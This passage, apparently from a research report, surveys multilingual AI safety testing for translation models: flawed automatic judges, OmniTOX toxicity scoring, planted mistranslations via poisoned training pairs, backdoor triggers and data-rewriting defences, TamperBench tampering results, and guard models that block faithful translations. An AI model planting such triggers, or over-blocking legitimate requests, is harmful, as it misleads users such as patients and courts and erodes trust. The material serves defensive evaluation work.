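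In the official bodies' joint test, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. When they checked an automatic judge's labels, they disagreed with 18.9% of those for Japanese answers, 15.0% for Telugu and 10.6% for Mandarin. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so an automatic judge isn't necessarily reliable in a well-resourced language.

The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, it overlooked refusals unless they came at the start, where English refusals usually are. The reviewers also had trouble with confused answers. One model answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English. In a French test, a model that was supposed to avoid discussing space travel agreed to decode a scrambled question about the first moon landing. It passed because it wrongly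 decoded the question as one about the world's largest country. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label during the exercise and recommend further labels for gibberish, off-topic answers and mixed languages.

Adding a second automatic judge may not help. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals in English and five Indian languages, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

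κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Two automatic judges agreed well in every language, with scores from 0.86 to 0.90. But when native speakers reviewed 320 of the first judge's labels in each Indian language, their agreement with the judge was only 0.56 in Telugu, compared with at least 0.85 in the others. The two judges evidently made many of the same mistakes in Telugu. Four requests accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements, so someone reading the disputed answers could have found most of the problem quickly.

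A judge can also make different errors on a model's answers after the model is fine-tuned. After the harmless fine-tuning by Nikkumbh and colleagues, the guard model flagged 17.9% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers, up from 5.2%. Three native Korean readers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written each answer, confirmed that harmful answers had increased, but by about 40% to 75% as much as the guard had estimated. The share of answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points, perhaps because the fine-tuned model wrote in a different style. Human readers therefore need to compare answers from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which are which.

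### A test that a small community could run

Each answer should be labelled as refused, complied or confused. The test should also include harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, found that a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. A model like that would be of little use to a community, however well it scored on harmful requests.

Testers should report results separately for each language. Llama refused 100% of Dahir's requests in English and 7% in Somali, a difference that the average of 53.5% would hide. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends separate results for dialects, scripts and kinds of harm, along with a record of how often reviewers disagreed. If users mix languages, testers should also include mixed text, since good results in English and in Hindi may not hold for a sentence that contains both.

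Few outsiders are likely to do this work. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 207 safety studies and found that only 18 had meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. The test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* took two hours on one laptop, and other groups can adapt it to a new language. But it used groups of 25 and 50 requests. With 25, the upper limit for the true harmful-answer rate was 30% to 43%, which is too high to certify a model as safe.

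Tiny Aya made an error when it translated a request that it should have refused or answered, but the court's translation model is right to translate a threat. A tester should therefore send the same harmful sentence twice, once as text to translate and once as a request to carry out, and score the two answers separately. With a single score, a model that translates everything could look safe because it never carries out a request.

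## Detecting insults and slants added in translation

A translation model can pass every refusal test and still insert an insult into a harmless sentence. A checker has to compare the translation with its source to find this added toxicity, often in a language that nobody on the team can read. Meta's OmniTOX, which Alastruey and colleagues used to test their own translation models, accepts text in about 1,600 languages. But it detects only abusive language, so it would miss a changed dose or a reversed witness statement. Other tests can find such errors, but only if the tester knows which words to check or has an unaltered model for comparison.

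### How OmniTOX scores a translation

OmniTOX first uses an encoder called OmniSONAR to turn a sentence into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so sentences that mean the same thing in different languages get similar numbers. A small neural network then turns those numbers into a toxicity score, z. Meta trained this network on about 60,000 sentences in 30 languages. People had labelled each sentence as toxic if it contained profanity or language that may incite hatred, violence or abuse against a person or group, and as non-toxic otherwise.

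The score can be any positive or negative number, and a standard formula converts it into a probability that the sentence is toxic:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%.

The classifier scores harmless text higher in some languages than in others. Without a correction, ordinary translations into a high-scoring language would seem to add toxicity. The team therefore calculated each language's usual score, μ, by averaging over harmless sentences from BOUQuET, a professionally written multilingual test set. The added toxicity of a translation is then

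Δ = (z of target − μ of target) − (z of source − μ of source)

OmniTOX flags a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and the target's probability of toxicity exceeds 0.20. The team set the threshold so that about 5% of BOUQuET's own translation pairs would exceed it. The second condition excludes cases where a tiny change between two very low scores looks large.

Suppose that an English sentence about a teacher scores −3.0, and that harmless English usually scores −3.2. Its Odia translation scores −0.9, and harmless Odia usually scores −2.8. (All these numbers are invented.) Then

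source: −3.0 − (−3.2) = 0.2

target: −0.9 − (−2.8) = 1.9

Δ = 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7

p = 1 / (1 + e⁰·⁹) = 0.29

With a threshold of 1.2, OmniTOX flags the translation. If harmless Odia usually scored −1.5, Δ would be only 0.4 and the same translation would pass.

The second condition could miss insults in some languages because it uses the target's score without the correction for language. A probability above 0.20 requires a score above about −1.4. If harmless text in some language usually scored −5, an insult that raised the score by three points would bring the probability to only 12%, and the tool would not flag it. Alastruey and colleagues do not report whether any language has scores that low.

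### What the published results cover

Meta measured the OmniTOX classifier's accuracy by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. OmniTOX averaged 0.86 across 30 languages, compared with 0.80 for Meta's previous classifier. AUC for individual languages ranged from 0.664 to 0.972. In the language with the lowest AUC, the harmless sentence scored higher in about one pair out of three.

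Only those 30 languages have test results, so accuracy in the other 1,570 or so is unknown. Most of the 30 had between 137 and 245 test sentences each, too few to measure accuracy precisely.

The classifier may work in languages it was not trained on, since a version trained only on English and Spanish still averaged 0.82 across the 30 languages. But an average can hide failures in individual languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on one language at a time and tested each on 14. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A classifier trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, while one trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic.

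Adding more languages to the training data made detection worse in some languages. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one classifier on all 14 languages, the score fell from 80 to 64 in Persian, from 79 to 66 in Bengali and from 78 to 62 in Malay, while scores in English, French and Spanish improved. Training on a few languages that had transferred well to one another raised the Persian, Bengali and Malay scores above their original levels. A community choosing a classifier should therefore look for test results in its own language, or failing that in a closely related one, and give less weight to the number of languages supported.

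Alastruey and colleagues then used OmniTOX to check four translation models on BOUQuET sentences in 207 languages.

| Translation model | Flagged, into English | Flagged, from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3 billion weights) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |

All the rates are below 1.5%, and the team concludes that none of the models adds a meaningful amount of toxicity. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary, harmless sentences, but the team warns that BOUQuET may contain little that would trigger added toxicity. A model that insulted one politician whenever his name came up would get the same low rates if the test never mentioned him.

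The much lower rates for translation from English are also hard to interpret. The models may add fewer insults in other languages, or OmniTOX may miss more of them. English and Spanish made up about 40% of its training data. Speakers of a low-resource language mostly read translations from English (the second column), where the classifier has been tested least.

### Word lists and the MinTox filter

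An earlier study shows how much the choice of test sentences matters. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used NLLB-200 to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a test set that inserts descriptions of people into fixed templates, as in "I am a disabled parent". The English sentences contained no listed insults, but the model added some in translation. For example, it translated "gangly" in "Hi! I'm a gangly child" with a Catalan word meaning "bastard".

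The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5%, depending on the language. It was above 2% in six languages: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. The maximum was 5% partly because the team removed languages with higher rates, assuming their word lists were faulty. General test sentences produced far fewer insults. Native speakers checked the flagged translations of these sentences in a handful of languages and confirmed only four insults in Kinyarwanda and one in Chinese.

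A language's rate of added toxicity had almost no correlation with its general translation quality (−0.06), so a high quality score is no evidence that a model's translations are free of added insults.

The study detected toxicity by searching translations for words on a list for each language. Unlike a classifier, such a list can be inspected and corrected by anyone who reads the language. But many listed words also have harmless meanings. Native speakers found that 59% of the flagged translations in Simplified Chinese and 36% in Western Persian were false alarms, compared with less than 1% in Basque. The study had to leave out 27 languages, including Odia, because its software could not separate their words reliably enough to match them against a list.

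Meta researchers then used the same lists in MinTox, a filter that removes insults during translation (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023, *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*). The model first translates as usual. If the translation contains a listed word and the source does not, the filter bans that word and the model translates the sentence again. This doesn't require retraining the model.

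The MinTox filter removed between 25% and 95% of the added toxicity, with the best results for written translations. The filter relied on the same word lists used to measure its success, so replacing a listed insult with an unlisted one would have counted as an improvement. A manual check suggests that such replacements were not the main reason for the results. In translations from English speech into Spanish text, confirmed insults fell from 826 to 76, including 17 that the list had missed.

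Removing an insult did not always produce a correct translation. In one Catalan example, MinTox replaced an insult for a "hearing-impaired girl" with a nonsense phrase that included the English word "herring". In another, the description of a "hunky grandma" changed from a word meaning "idiot" to one meaning "donkey", which is also an insult but was not on the list of banned words. Of the 21 listed insults that remained in Catalan, 17 were the same word, which the model had produced again from a different sequence of tokens.

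The filter also does nothing when the source contains a listed word. This prevents it from censoring a faithful translation, but if the threat to the witness contained a listed word, MinTox would leave in an ethnic slur that the model had added. OmniTOX compares how toxic the source and the translation are, so it could in principle flag that translation.

### Errors that contain no insult

Many harmful mistranslations are polite, so a toxicity score would not reveal them. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) collects examples from translated exam questions. In French, a 14-year-old boy who had grown breasts became a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. In Romanian, a price per pound became the same price per kilogram. In Slovenian, "without resolve" became "with decision".

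It would also miss a translation that softened the threat to the witness, because the target would be less toxic than the source and Δ would be negative. Alastruey and colleagues call this deleted toxicity and do not test for it because, in their experience, users consider added toxicity more serious. For a court, a deleted threat may be worse. The same formula could flag large negative values of Δ, although the team does not report trying this.

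Slant is even harder to define. Translating "the protesters asked for a meeting" as "the protesters demanded a meeting" adds no insult, and might be acceptable in a single case. But a model that does this only for one party's supporters misrepresents them. *Stance Drift* (2026) found that language models often failed to preserve a writer's position when they helped compose messages, and argued that developers should test for this separately. The paper did not study translations, but its argument applies equally well to them.

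General quality scores are an alternative that catches some of these errors, but they work least well when one important word is wrong in an otherwise good sentence. Alastruey and colleagues found that a model had translated a Swedish sentence about a cucumber as one about a tomato. Human raters would mark this as a serious error, but the automatic scores stayed high because the rest of the sentence was correct.

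Researchers have also built tools specifically to detect serious errors. In a 2021 competition to detect errors with consequences for health, safety, law or money, the best English–German system reached a correlation of only 0.55 with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in translated farm machinery manuals, reports this figure and notes that simple rules can find wrong numbers and units with few false alarms.

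More recent results look better, though the task was easier. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) took English sentences with correct Greek translations and had two experts plant one error in a copy of each translation. It tested five general encoders, which compare sentences by meaning as OmniSONAR does, and COMETKiwi, a model built to score translations without a reference. The table shows how often each model scored the correct version higher than the altered one. Guessing would be right about half the time.

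| Planted error | Five general encoders | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 97–99% | 89% |
| Date or time | 93–100% | 72% |
| Name | 93–99% | 99% |
| Negation | 90–95% | 99% |
| Unit or currency | 76–86% | 90% |
| Tense | 47–71% | 83% |
| Pronoun | 40–61% | 89% |

The two kinds of tool have different weaknesses, so using both would catch more errors than using either alone. But each tool had a correct translation to compare with the altered one. A clinic that receives a single translation has only one score and cannot tell whether a better translation would have scored higher. COMETKiwi's scores for the correct and altered translations differed by an average of only 0.003 when the error was in a date, compared with 0.156 when it swapped who did what to whom. The tools may also work less well for Odia and Ngambay, which have far less digital text than Greek.

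Names can also be wrong in the reference translations that many scores depend on. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) replaced names in human reference translations, for example changing one painter to Pablo Picasso, and scored the same machine translations against the correct and altered references. A good metric should give a higher score with the correct reference. One common metric, chrF, gave a higher score with the altered reference 98% of the time, and the best metric tested did so 23% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics reliably detects a swapped name.

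This is consistent with the good results for names in Greek, because Kalogeros and colleagues put the wrong name in the translation and compared it directly with the English source, whereas Kim and colleagues put it in the reference. Testers worried about names should therefore check them against the source rather than rely on a reference-based score, especially if a stranger could have altered the reference translations.

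### Why planted words need their own test

The simplest way to check a name is to translate sentences that contain it. This check matters most for planted mistranslations, which affect only the chosen words.

Suppose that a model mistranslates a politician's name 20% of the time, the highest rate that Wang and colleagues (2024) found from Indonesian into English. If each sentence is an independent trial, the chance that 20 sentences with the name all come out right is

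0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. Now suppose that a tester uses 1,000 general sentences instead, and that the name occurs in one sentence out of 10,000. The chance that any given sentence reveals the error is 0.2 × 1/10,000, or one in 50,000, so the chance of missing it altogether is

(1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The tester would need about 150,000 general sentences to have a 95% chance of finding the error, but only 14 sentences that contain the name, which even a poorly funded group can test.

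Rarer errors need more sentences. If the model gets the name wrong only 1% of the time, a test of 20 sentences will miss the error 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 300 sentences. The calculation also assumes that the sentences differ enough to count as separate trials. Instagram's software, for example, mistranslated *alhamdulillah* only when it appeared with "Palestinian" and the flag. The model could translate twenty versions of "I met her yesterday" correctly and still get the name wrong in sentences about elections or crime.

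A useful list of terms to check would include politicians, ethnic and religious groups, disputed place names, medicines, numbers and words such as "not". Software can check many of the translations by looking for an accepted form of a name or the same digits. A speaker of the language has to list the accepted forms, because many languages change the ending of a name according to its role in the sentence. This check would miss an insult added to a correct name, as in "Dopey Einstein", so somebody also has to read the surrounding words or run a toxicity check on them.

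A targeted test finds errors only in the words it includes, which is its main weakness. A low error rate on 50 chosen names is good evidence about those names but almost none about others. General sentences are also worth testing because they can reveal broader damage that the list would miss.

### Translating into English before checking

If no good classifier exists for a language, a checker can translate the text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* compared this approach with classifiers that read the original language. When none of those classifiers had been trained on similar data, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best of them in 13 of 16 languages. When one had been, translation won in only three of seven languages.

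The 13 wins somewhat overstate translation's advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several translators and English classifiers for each language after seeing the results. When they used the same multilingual classifier on the original and translated texts, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on that choice.

Translating text and then using an ordinary classifier helped less for languages with less digital text and for those with poorer translation, so the method helps least in the languages with the fewest classifiers. In six of the seven lower-resource languages, it was still more accurate than asking Llama 3.1 to judge the original text.

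A tester could adapt the study's method for finding abusive posts to detect insults that a translation model has added. The suspect model translates an English sentence into Odia, and a second model translates the Odia back into English. An English classifier then scores the original sentence and the back-translation. Both texts are in English, so the tester doesn't need a baseline score for Odia. If the back-translation scores as much more toxic, one of the two models probably added an insult.

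The second translator must be independent of the suspect model. Suppose someone has trained a model, in both directions, on altered translation pairs that match a councillor's name with the Odia word for "thief". The model translates the name into Odia as "thief", and if it also translates the sentence back, it may turn "thief" into the name again. The returned English would then look correct, even though Odia readers see the insult.

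Two translation models with different names may not be independent. They may come from the same open-weight original, or their developers may have trained both on the same corrupted public dataset. A checker should choose a model with a different developer, a different starting model and, as far as anyone can tell, different training data. Many low-resource languages may have no such model. The classifier may not be independent of the translator either. Meta built OMT-NLLB on OmniSONAR, the encoder that the OmniTOX classifier uses, so both may get a word wrong if the encoder represents it badly.

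Nobody appears to have tested this back-translation check on a deliberately altered model, so its error rate is unknown. The second translator can also cause false results. It may soften an unfamiliar Odia slur or add an insult, and a general model with safety training may refuse to translate abusive text. NLLB-200 does not refuse, but it had the highest rate of flagged translations into English of the four models that Alastruey and colleagues tested. A speaker of Odia should read the flagged sentences before anyone accuses the first model's maker.

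### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

When a model has been fine-tuned from an open-weight original, the tester can run both on the same sentences and compare the translations. This helps detect slants, for which there is often no single correct translation. The tester can check whether fine-tuning made the model use "demanded" more often for one group than for another, without having to decide whether the word is acceptable.

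The test sentences should differ only in the group they mention, such as "The [group] teacher asked for a meeting". HolisticBias has suitable templates, though Costa-jussà and colleagues (2022) used them to compare languages and groups, not a fine-tuned model with its original. For two groups, A and B, the change in slant is

D = (fine-tuned A − fine-tuned B) − (original A − original B)

where each term is the share of sentences with a hostile or otherwise unfavourable translation. Suppose the original model produces such translations for 2% of the sentences about group A and 1% of those about group B. After fine-tuning, the shares are 9% and 2%. Then

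D = (9 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 6 percentage points

Subtracting the changes for group B matters because fine-tuning can accidentally make all translations worse, as it did for translation into English in the experiment by Alastruey and colleagues. Such damage should affect both groups about equally. With 200 sentences about each group, a six-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the test would still be worth repeating with new sentences.

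Subtracting the original model's difference matters because unaltered models also treat groups unequally. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, tested five general language models on European Parliament speeches and ranked eight political groups by translation quality in each of 420 combinations of source and target language. Speeches by the large parties of the left and right were consistently translated better than those by outsider parties.

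Lerner and Yvon's result shows that a gap between groups is weak evidence of tampering unless it is larger than the gap in the original model. The result does not prove that the models respond to party membership, because the study measured quality rather than slant, and parties also talk about different subjects in different styles.

Small changes in the wording of a request can also alter how an ordinary model translates. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models to translate recipes without naming the target language. The models did not ask which language the user wanted, and a single charged word in the request, such as "enemy" or "neighbour", changed what they did. Both models must therefore receive exactly the same instructions for a comparison to be fair.

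The original model's translation can also serve as the kind of second version that the Greek experiment relied on. Software can pick out sentences where the two models give different numbers, dates or names, so that a person can read them. Most differences will be harmless, since fine-tuning is meant to change how a model translates. Checking only names, numbers and negations would leave fewer sentences to read.

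This comparison cannot reveal an error that was already in the original model, because both models would make it. It also works poorly for a language that the original model could barely translate, as with the Llama model that Bathla and colleagues adapted to Odia. The tester can still compare how the fine-tuned model translates matched sentences about different groups, but has no baseline for judging whether fine-tuning caused any difference. An Odia speaker would have to check the translations against the source text.

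## Safeguards for developers, hosts and distributors

Tests on a finished model come after somebody has collected the data and paid for the training. Developers, hosting companies and distributors can act earlier, and they can also limit the damage afterwards. Suppose a health charity in Chad wants software to translate between French and Ngambay in its clinics. It collects 11,000 sentence pairs, about as many as Alastruey and colleagues had for Ngambay, fine-tunes an open-weight general model on them and publishes the result. Almost none of the evidence for existing safeguards comes from a language as small as Ngambay.

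### Records and samples of the sentence pairs

The charity's cheapest safeguard is to record where each translation pair came from, including the contributor, the translator and the date. The record cannot reveal a bad pair, but once someone finds one, the charity can check other pairs with the same contributor, translator or date.

Suppose that 20 volunteers supplied 550 pairs each, and that one of them altered 32. Xu and colleagues needed no more than that to plant "illegal immigrant" in a model fine-tuned on a much larger dataset. Someone who reads pairs at random would have to check about 1,030 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one:

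1 − (1 − 32/11,000)¹⁰³⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the charity has recorded who contributed each pair, it can read or discard that volunteer's other pairs and lose at most 5% of its data. Otherwise, it would have to read the remaining 10,000 or so pairs to be sure of finding the rest.

Whoever reads the pairs must know both languages and should not have supplied them. Software can do much of the checking when the text has a known published source. For example, a program can compare each Bible verse in Ngambay with the publisher's file, even if it can't translate the language.

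Records fail if contributors lie or contribute under several names. If a volunteer copied sentences from a public dataset, the record should also name the dataset, so that the charity can remove everything that came from it if it proves corrupted.

Automatic filters for toxic text can remove the wrong sentences. Dan and colleagues warn that they can misclassify local idioms, dialect features and slurs that a group has reclaimed. Even a sentence correctly identified as toxic may be worth keeping in a translation dataset, because the model may need it to learn a word. The German–English model whose clean training data contained "immigrant" four times or fewer could not produce the word. If a filter removes every pair that mentions rape or suicide, the charity's model may be unable to translate what a patient tells a nurse about either.

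### Rewriting the data before training

A newer proposal is to have a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning begins. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, first search a trusted collection for the harmless examples most similar to the one in question. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software compares the lists by the angle between them:

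similarity(x, b) = (x · b) / (|x| |b|)

Here x is the training example, b is a harmless example, and a higher value means the two texts are more alike. The rewriting model receives the training example and its closest harmless matches, then writes a safe version of the training example. Only the rewritten examples are used for fine-tuning.

Halloran and Bhatt tested this on four open-weight models with one to eight billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on data containing five kinds of planted trigger, then measured how often each model carried out a harmful request when the trigger was present. The times in the table cover rewriting, training, and answering the test requests, for one model and one kind of trigger.

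| Defence | Harmful-answer rate with the trigger | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | – |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 14% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% | 95.5% |
| CleanGen, which filters the model's output as it writes | 49.0% | 619% |

Rewriting worked better than the older defences on average and added little time, but the trigger still worked almost one time in three, which is a serious fault. Results ranged from 16.5% for a Qwen model to 44.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Halloran and Bhatt prove mathematically that adding harmless examples makes a safe rewrite more likely, but their proof doesn't show how much more likely.

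They did not report a test on translation data, where rewriting could itself do harm. If the rewriting model softens a threat in the Ngambay sentence but not in the French one, the pair will train the translation model to soften threats. If it softens both, the translation model gets no training on threats. A planted phrase such as "illegal immigrant" may look acceptable and survive unchanged. The rewriting model would also have to write good Ngambay, which is the ability the charity is trying to create.

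If the charity adds general instructions and answers to its data, as Google did for TranslateGemma, the method would suit those examples better. They are usually in English or another widely spoken language, and rewriting them would not break the link between a sentence and its translation.

### What a hosted service can see

If the charity uploads its data to a hosted fine-tuning service, the host can run a guard model over the examples and refuse to train on harmful ones. It can also test whether the finished model refuses harmful requests before handing it over.

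When no guard model covers a language, a host could translate the training examples into English and check the translations. This isn't reliable for Ngambay, because the fine-tuning job is needed precisely because no good translator exists. Parallel data partly solves this, since the host can check the French sentence, which should mean the same as the Ngambay one. A French guard model would have a fair chance of catching openly harmful requests that someone had added to the data. But it would pass a neutral French sentence about a government minister even if the paired Ngambay sentence called him a thief.

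Customers can also disguise harmful data. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers built training sets that make a model harmful without setting off a host's checks. A host therefore needs to test the finished model as well as the data. Another reason to check both is that Li and colleagues found that a defence aimed at one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped an attack at another.

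OpenAI, a large host, closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones from 6 January 2027, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products that it is retiring. OpenAI gives no reason there. A new customer today could not repeat the experiment in which He and colleagues used the service to plant refusals in GPT-4o. The charity could not fine-tune an OpenAI model for its clinics either, but it could still pay a company such as Thinking Machines or Together AI to train an open-weight model, or train one on its own computer.

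A host can screen fine-tuning data only while it holds the weights, because the examples then have to pass through its machines. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it with free software, so no company sees the examples. The original developer could build a filter into its training program, but the user can choose a different one. Screening also stops protecting a hosted model once the customer downloads it, because the customer can then fine-tune it again in private.

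Hossain and colleagues conclude that defences applied during or after fine-tuning mainly suit companies that control the process. For open-weight models, the defence has to be in the weights before the developer releases them.

### How well resistant models held up in TamperBench

Several research groups have trained models to keep refusing harmful requests even after somebody tampers with them. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test these defences under the same conditions, because earlier papers used different attacks and measures. According to a review they cite, papers often reported that a defence survived thousands of steps of harmful training, but outside testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred.

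The team tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Six kinds used harmful training examples, and two used only ordinary text to imitate accidental damage. The ninth changed the model's intermediate calculations while it was running, without changing its weights. For each kind of fine-tuning, the team tried 40 variations on every model and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

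This limit excludes broken models. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful on the benchmark had dropped from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, so its answers might have been of little use.

TamperBench scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliant, detailed and convincing answers. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Smaller models tended to score lower, but mostly because their answers were vaguer, not because they refused more often. In a limited check, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as smaller ones.

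For its multilingual test, the team used NLLB-200 to translate the harmful training examples into French. The average score after fine-tuning on the translations was 0.76, compared with 0.82 after the same kind of training on the original examples. Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, and this test extends their finding to a much larger group of models. But French has plenty of digital text, and the team did not repeat the test in a low-resource language. The result is therefore only weak evidence about what harmful Ngambay examples would do, and it provides no evidence about whether a model would keep refusing requests written in Ngambay.

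Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to be more robust. The most robust, TAR, reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious tampering, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, while the ordinary version refused 10%. But the training also greatly reduced TAR's ability. Before any tampering, it scored 18% on the knowledge test, against about 45% for the ordinary model. This was partly because TAR did not follow the required answer format, but even with more lenient marking it reached only 24%. A model with so much less ability would be a poor starting point for a new language.

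Another version, CRL, is more promising for honest users. Its average score after fine-tuning on ordinary text was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model, and its knowledge score was about the same. CRL gave almost no protection against malicious tampering, but the charity mainly needs to avoid damaging the model's refusals by accident. The fine-tuning result comes from one model and ordinary English text, so the charity would still have to test its own model.

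The team also tested seven published defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a weaker attack that used shorter training and only 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, once the team had adjusted it to that attack, cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of the defences in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

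Slipping a few harmful examples into the charity's data is more like the weaker attack, so a resistant model might help against a stranger who does this. Someone who downloads the model to make it harmful controls the whole process, and current defences will hardly slow them down. These defences also protect only refusals, so they would not stop a model from learning to translate one medicine's name as another.

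### Testing the file that users will get

Before release, the charity should run the checks for refusals, added toxicity and important names on both its model and the original. It should test the exact files it will publish. Any smaller version for phones needs its own test, because storing weights less precisely can change a translation.

Publishing the results helps users, but if every test sentence is public, a saboteur can learn which names to avoid. The charity can publish most of the test, keep some names private, and change those names with each release.

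If a test reveals a planted mistranslation, further training on clean data can remove it, provided the data includes the affected word. Retraining from the original model without the suspect pairs is safer, because the charity may not know what else the model learned from those pairs. The computing for 11,000 pairs costs little, so whether retraining is practical depends on the charity's records.

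### Guard models and PolyGuard's 17 languages

Once people are using the model, a guard model can check their requests and its answers. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model for 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. The list does not include Swahili, Amharic or Odia, let alone Ngambay. PolyGuard could check the French text in the charity's translations, but it was not trained on the Ngambay text.

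Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples, about three quarters of them machine translations from English. Automatic judges labelled the English versions, and the team copied those labels to the translations. People who checked 50 examples in each language rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average and nearly always gave a translation the same safety label as its source.

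On its developers' own test, PolyGuard's F1 score was 87 for harmful requests and 74 for harmful answers, compared with 68 and 66 for Llama Guard 3. That test favors PolyGuard because its examples came from the same collection as much of PolyGuard's training data. On two tests from other researchers, PolyGuard's score fell from 94 in English to 86 in other languages on MultiJail, and from 72 to 35 on XSafety. Every guard's score fell on XSafety, so the test itself may be part of the reason.

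Older guards varied widely between languages. The table gives the share of toxic texts that four of them caught in collections from single languages.

| Guard model | English | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 80.3% | 86.5% | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| DuoGuard | 93.7% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| MD-Judge | 68.5% | 56.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.0% | 53.8% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

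The collections contain different kinds of text, so comparisons between columns are rough. Even so, DuoGuard caught nearly everything in English and almost nothing in Ukrainian, which has far more digital text than Ngambay.

OmniTOX accepts far more languages than PolyGuard, but it looks only for abuse and would miss a request for help with fraud.

The smallest version of PolyGuard has half a billion weights, small enough to run beside a translation model on an ordinary laptop. It scored 84 for detecting harmful requests, close to the full version's score, but only 67 for detecting harmful answers. Clinics without a reliable internet connection could use it for French. But a guard is a separate program, so anyone who downloads the charity's model can run the model without a guard.

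### When a guard blocks a faithful translation

The figures for the older guards measure only the share of toxic texts they caught, so a guard that flagged every sentence would score 100% even though it would block all translation.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even if a guard is fairly accurate. Suppose that the charity's clinics send 10,000 requests a month and that 20 of them are attempts at misuse. The guard catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) Then

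correct alarms: 0.90 × 20 = 18

false alarms: 0.03 × 9,980 ≈ 299

About 94% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. These errors would be more common in medicine, courts and news, because guards flag violence, sex, drugs and self-harm, which come up often in those fields. If the guard blocks a leaflet about overdoses, the patient may not learn what dose of a medicine is dangerous. If it blocks a witness's account of an assault, a court may lose evidence or adjourn while it looks for an interpreter. A news service could be unable to translate a report of a massacre.

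The same rate of false alarms harms Ngambay speakers more than French speakers, because French speakers can try another translation service and Ngambay speakers may not have one.

Better training will not remove all of these errors, because people disagree about what is harmful. Three annotators judged each example in the PolyGuard check, and their agreement on safety labels was low, given that such labels are used to decide whether a nurse can read a sentence. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

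The charity can avoid most false alarms by using the guard to compare each translation with its source and flag harm that the model added, as OmniTOX does for abuse. It can then show a flagged translation with a warning and the original text instead of hiding it. If users can also ask the model open questions, a guard can block harmful requests without affecting translations. An application that only offers translation has less need to block requests, though a general model may sometimes follow an instruction in the text it was supposed to translate.

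### Signed files

A charity that publishes a translation model can sign the file so that users can detect later changes. Signing software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. It combines the hash with a private key, which only the charity holds, to produce a signature. A user's software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature using the matching public key. If a distributor has added a LoRA update to the weights, the check fails.

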